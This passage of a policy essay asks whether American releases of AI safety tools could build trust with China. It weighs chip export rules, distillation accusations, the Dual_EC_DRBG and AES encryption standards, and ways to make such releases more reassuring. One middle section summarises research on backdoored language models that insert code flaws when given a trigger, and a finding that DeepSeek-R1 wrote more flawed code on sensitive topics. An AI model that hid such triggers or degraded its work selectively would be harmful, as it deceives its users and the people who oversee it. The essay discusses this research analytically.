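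Some experts treat openness as a purely commercial question. In July 2024 Robin Li, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, called open-source models an "智商税", or "IQ tax", meaning something only the gullible pay for. He argued that closed models performed better for the same cost. Baidu was selling closed models at the time and later released open-source models of its own.

It is unclear whether any senior Chinese official has publicly discussed Petri or Inspect, let alone described either as a sign of American goodwill. A CAICT report cites foreign work on model weaknesses and jailbreaking, which is evidence that Chinese specialists read such material. But they can value it without drawing any conclusion about the United States.

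Officials may not have commented on the tools because they haven't noticed them, regard them as a matter for engineers, or prefer not to praise an American company in public. A survey or interviews could distinguish between these explanations better than a search for speeches.

### Releases alongside restrictions

Chinese observers see American releases alongside everything else American companies and officials do. OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers from its API in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve. A Chinese-owned laboratory in Singapore can therefore download Petri but cannot use Claude to run it.

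OpenAI and Anthropic have also accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic argued that models built this way may lack the original's safeguards. If the accusations are true, the US companies have a sound reason to restrict access, but the Chinese government may still see the restrictions as part of an effort to hold China back.

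Chinese officials may not see the behaviour of private firms as separate from that of the American government. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers, who treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power. Officials who share this view will probably blame Washington when companies withhold their work, as well as credit it when they publish.

The chip rule of 16 November 2026 clearly came from the US government itself. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Trump administration issued it just as the president began his trip to meet Xi. It took effect on 19 November, the day they met. While earlier controls focused on chip sales, the new rule also covers Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad.

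According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, and an Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and it can apply to chips already installed in a data centre if their use changes. Exporters also need a licence to send certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

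A well-meaning government might have issued the same rule. The Commerce Department was under pressure at home after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, and a country can want its rival's AI to be both safe and weaker than its own. The rule is therefore not proof of hostility, but it could still more than cancel the effect of the safety release. If 60 percent of well-meaning senders and 90 percent of selfish ones would tighten controls this way, an official who began at 30 percent trust would end at about 25 percent after seeing both the release and the chip rule.

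The same rule contained a concession, the removal of an earlier export control on the weights of advanced AI models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). That control belonged to a Biden-era regulation that the government had already said it would not enforce, so the government gave up almost nothing by removing it, and the removal is unlikely to have impressed Chinese officials.

### How Washington reads Chinese releases

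American reactions to Chinese models show how a government responds when its rival publishes. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with open weights and a licence that let anyone use it. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Three months later, the House of Representatives' select committee on China published a report whose subtitle described DeepSeek as the Communist Party's latest tool for spying, stealing and evading export controls.

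The AI Action Plan similarly told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and to look into the risk of backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. Few people in Washington seem to have considered whether DeepSeek's open release of its models was evidence of China's peaceful intentions.

American companies were less troubled. In October 2025 Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said that the company's customer service relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, which he called good, fast and cheap. Airbnb could use Qwen without trusting the Chinese government. Similarly, a Chinese laboratory could adopt an American safety test even if its government distrusted the test, and the government's suspicion would not make the laboratory's models less safe.

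A Chinese safety tool could meet with even more suspicion than a Chinese chatbot. An American official might say that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard filter, which flags politically sensitive topics, is censorship disguised as safety. A Chinese official might react the same way to an American tool, since the US government wants AI founded on American values.

### Hidden functions

Some recipients also fear that a tool has functions its publisher has not disclosed. Pakistan, for example, suspected a "kill switch" in American nuclear locks. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in its H20 chips, which it had designed for sale to China. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The Chinese concern had some basis, because some members of the US Congress had been proposing that exported chips report their location.

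Ordinary code is easier to trust because a Chinese security team can remove any part of a testing program that contacts a foreign server and build its own copy. Skilled programmers can still hide flaws in the code, however.

Hidden behaviour in model weights is much harder to find and remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under common cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no practical test will find.

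It can also be hard to tell a planted fault from an accident. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned subjects sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese content rules, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had done it on purpose. A suspicious government could easily have concluded that the flaws were deliberate.

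### Two American encryption standards

Cryptographers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a government that recommends a way to protect secrets may also want to read those secrets. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has handled this problem well in one case and badly in another.

In 1997 the US standards agency NIST invited cryptographers from anywhere in the world to propose algorithms for a new Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It accepted 15 candidates in 1998 and published them. The designers had to explain their choices, and they spent the next two years trying to break each other's work and presenting the results at open conferences. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The US government later approved AES for its own top-secret information.

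A government that wanted to plant a weakness in AES would hardly have let hostile experts examine every candidate for years, chosen a foreign design and then relied on it for its own secrets. People around the world now use AES. But even this much openness did not persuade China to depend on an American standard for everything. It developed a national cipher, SM4, and promotes Chinese algorithms for sensitive uses.

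The bad example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted it, and NIST published it in a standard in 2006. It relies on two public points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve. In outline, the generator keeps a secret number *s*, releases most of the digits of *sQ* as its random output, and uses *sP* to produce the next secret number.

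In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, pointed out a danger. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. That person can recover *sQ* by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and then calculate

*d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ* = *sP*

which gives the generator's next secret number and with it all the later output. Outsiders could not tell whether anyone knew *d*, because the standard did not explain convincingly where *P* and *Q* had come from. In 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had planted the weakness deliberately. NIST told people to stop using the method and later withdrew it.

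Anyone could read both standards, so publication alone cannot explain why cryptographers trusted AES and suspected Dual_EC. Outsiders could see how the designers of AES had arrived at each part, but Dual_EC required them to accept two unexplained numbers from a spy agency. The weights of a safety filter are also unexplained numbers, and there are vastly more of them. A publisher can reduce the suspicion by also releasing the training data and code, so that a recipient can train its own version and never has to run the original.

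Dual_EC also damaged trust in later American standards, including ones with no known fault. If anyone found a deliberate backdoor in one American safety tool, the publishers of the others could expect to be asked whether theirs had backdoors too.

### Making a release more reassuring

A publisher that wants to reassure a foreign government could start by visibly accepting a disadvantage. It could publish its own model's worst results along with the test, or promise to run the test on every new model and delay any that failed. The promise would constrain the publisher, since reporters and competitors would notice a missing score. A release that shows the publisher's own product in first place makes the government more wary.

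Giving advance notice is easier. The US government could use the AI dialogue to tell Chinese officials that an American institute will publish a test next month, explain why, and ask for comments on the draft. This would follow Osgood's rules more closely and make the release an act of the government as well as of the institute. Chinese officials would also have time to form an opinion before they read about the test in the news.

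Joint authorship should reduce reactive devaluation. In the Californian study, 44 percent approved of the disarmament plan when it was attributed to Gorbachev, 80 percent when attributed to neutral analysts, and 90 percent when attributed to Reagan. A test written by American and Chinese researchers might similarly be better received in both countries, although the study did not try a joint proposal. Co-authors would also know where every part of the test came from, which matters to anyone who remembers Dual_EC. Hawks on either side could still dismiss the test as the work of compromised researchers.

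Supporting users would probably be the most convincing step, because the publisher has to keep paying for it. A company could fund documentation in Chinese, answer questions from Chinese laboratories and fix the faults they report. Anthropic could go further and let approved Chinese testers use Claude as Petri's auditor and judge, with a strict limit on the number of messages. Anthropic would risk some distillation of Claude and have to defend the decision in Washington. A company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to accept either.
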